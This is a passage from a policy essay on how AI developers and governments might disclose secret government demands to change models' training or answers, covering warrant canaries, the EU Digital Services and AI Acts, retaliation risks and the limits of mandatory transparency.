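Some legal orders forbid the recipient to reveal them. In 2014 Twitter drafted a report with the exact number of national security requests it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI wouldn't let it publish the figures, so Twitter sued. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the restriction, accepting that exact numbers could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. Companies may publish such numbers only in ranges, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

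Those rules concern demands for information about users, so on their face they don't stop a developer from revealing that an official wanted different answers. But governments can also require secrecy about changes to a product. In early 2025, press reports revealed that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple, which could not discuss the order, stopped offering its strongest encryption to new users there. India's rules on blocking online content also require confidentiality, although Twitter sent Lumen the order about the BBC documentary.

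Numerical bands would be a poor fit for demands on training. A developer might receive only three such demands in a year, and one of them could change answers for every user. The same band, 0 to 99, would be reported whether the developer received none or 60. The security argument for bands is also weaker here, because a suspect learns little about surveillance from knowing that a government wanted different answers about a border.

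A *warrant canary* is a regular statement that a company has received no secret order of a certain kind. If an order arrives, the company drops the statement, so readers can infer that one may have arrived. Reddit included a canary in its report for 2014 and left it out the following year, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything about it either way. Apple's 2013 canary also disappeared from later reports, but readers couldn't be sure why, since a company might drop one because of an order, a change of lawyer or a mistake.

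A general canary, stating that no government had influenced a model's training, would be useless, since Estonia's request for a chatbot that follows its curriculum could force the developer to drop it. A narrow one could work better. With each new model, the developer could state that no secret order had affected how it answers questions about elections, borders or political leaders. If version 6.1 carried the statement and version 6.2 didn't, researchers would know which two versions to compare. But each canary works only once, and it may not be lawful everywhere. Australia, for example, forbids people to reveal whether certain warrants about journalists' sources exist.

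The best solution would be to limit how long the orders can stay secret. A law could lift the secrecy of any order to change a public model's answers after one year, unless the government persuaded a judge to renew it. In the meantime, the developer could give the full entry to an auditor with the right clearance and count the order in its published total. Only legislation can provide this, and governments that would want secret changes are the least likely to pass it.

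### European duties and the models they miss

The EU requires more disclosure from companies than the United States does. Under the Digital Services Act, a provider must report each year the number of orders it receives from member states' authorities, sorted by country and type of illegal content. When a provider receives an order about a user's content, it must generally tell the user. Small firms are exempt from the yearly reports unless they run a very large service.

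But the Act counts orders against *specific items* of illegal content. A regulator's request to change a post-training policy doesn't concern a specific item, so a provider could leave it out of its report and still comply. The Act also covers only intermediary services, such as hosting services, online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT now has the duties of a very large search engine, but a developer that sells a model to a bank through a programming interface, or publishes the model's weights, may have no service that the Act covers. The Act could therefore cover a model when people use it to search the web but not when it answers the bank's customers.

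The EU's AI Act applies to the model itself, but neither the public summary nor the technical documentation it requires from providers of general-purpose models has a dedicated field for government demands. The summary describes the model's training content on a European Commission form and lists the largest web domains the provider scraped. The technical documentation, which the provider keeps for regulators, includes the main design choices and the reasons for them. A government's request could be one of those reasons, but the public doesn't see this documentation.

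The Commission could close much of the gap by adding a question to the public form about whether any public authority has asked the provider to add, remove or change training data, or to alter the model's answers on public affairs. Providers already have to fill in the form, whether or not their model runs on a platform. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, might need to amend the AI Act first, because the form is meant to describe training content and may not cover demands about post-training. The question should also cover requests from the Commission itself, which would not appear in the Digital Services Act's count of member states' orders.

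### Retaliation, cost and futility

A developer that exposes a government's demands may face retaliation. Vietnam could have blocked Threads, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. This is a serious objection to voluntary reports, because the most open company takes the greatest risk. A legal duty to report helps somewhat, since the developer can tell a government that it has no choice and that its competitors must report too. But it won't protect staff in a country that ignores foreign law, so the developer would still need to be able to delay an entry. Requiring officials to report instead avoids most of this problem, because the company doesn't have to accuse anyone. The JAWBONE Act also includes a complaint process for companies and a promise that the federal government won't retaliate against those that use it,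 although it would be difficult to prove that a company later lost contracts as punishment.

Some officials would surely respond by moving to private phones and unrecorded meetings, and the House committee's account of European officials' meetings with platforms suggests how much can happen in conversation. The JAWBONE Act's log covers spoken requests, but it depends on employees reporting themselves, which they may not want to do. Developers are a better place for a safeguard, because one executive can take a phone call, but retraining a model takes several people who need written instructions. If the law requires a reason for each change to political answers, somebody has to write down the real reason or lie, and falsifying a record is riskier than not keeping one.

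Cost is a weaker objection. A small developer that receives no demands could file one line a year. The expensive parts are measuring how many conversations a demand affects and paying for an audit. A law could reserve those duties for developers with many users, much as the Digital Services Act does. It shouldn't exempt small developers from reporting the number of demands they receive, though, because a company with ten employees and one large government customer may find it especially hard to refuse a demand.

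The hardest objection is that disclosure may change nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that require developers to describe their training data. The same mistakes are easy to make in laws on disclosing government demands, though the paper doesn't discuss them.

They call the first a *specification gap*, where a law requires information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their data sources and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. A developer could answer correctly without revealing that a ministry had persuaded it to leave out a newspaper's archive. A law requiring disclosure of government demands would have the same flaw if it counted only formal orders, as OpenAI's count of zero for the EU shows. The remedy is to define a demand broadly and require developers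 to report separately what happened to the model.

An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody can check whether a disclosure is true. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely verify a description of training data by questioning the model, and that complaints may have to come from data workers or vendors who know the description is false. Government demands can be easier to check because the government and the developer can each keep a record of them. If the federal log listed twelve contacts with a developer and the developer reported nine, an auditor could ask about the other three. This is the strongest reason to require disclosure from both sides. The check works only for governments that keep a log, so disclosure of demands from Vietnam would still depend on the company's honesty.

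The *impact gap* is the difference between publishing information and changing what anyone does. Shen and colleagues cite research that found most people neither understand nor use the mass of information that mandatory disclosure produces. They also cite an analysis of 18 transparency policies, which found that disclosures were often ineffective. Platform reports give little reason for optimism either, since years of published figures don't seem to have deterred Turkey.

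One reply is that these reports can be useful even if only a few journalists, researchers and lawyers read them, as Aroon Deep did with India's orders in Lumen. Disclosure could also have a legal effect that platform reports have mostly lacked. The users in *Murthy* couldn't tie a restriction on their posts to a particular demand, and an entry with the official's words, the date and the resulting change would provide much of that link. Combined with a right to sue, such entries could deter American officials. They would do little to restrain a foreign ministry beyond the reach of American courts, but people who knew about its request could at least look up the missing facts elsewhere.
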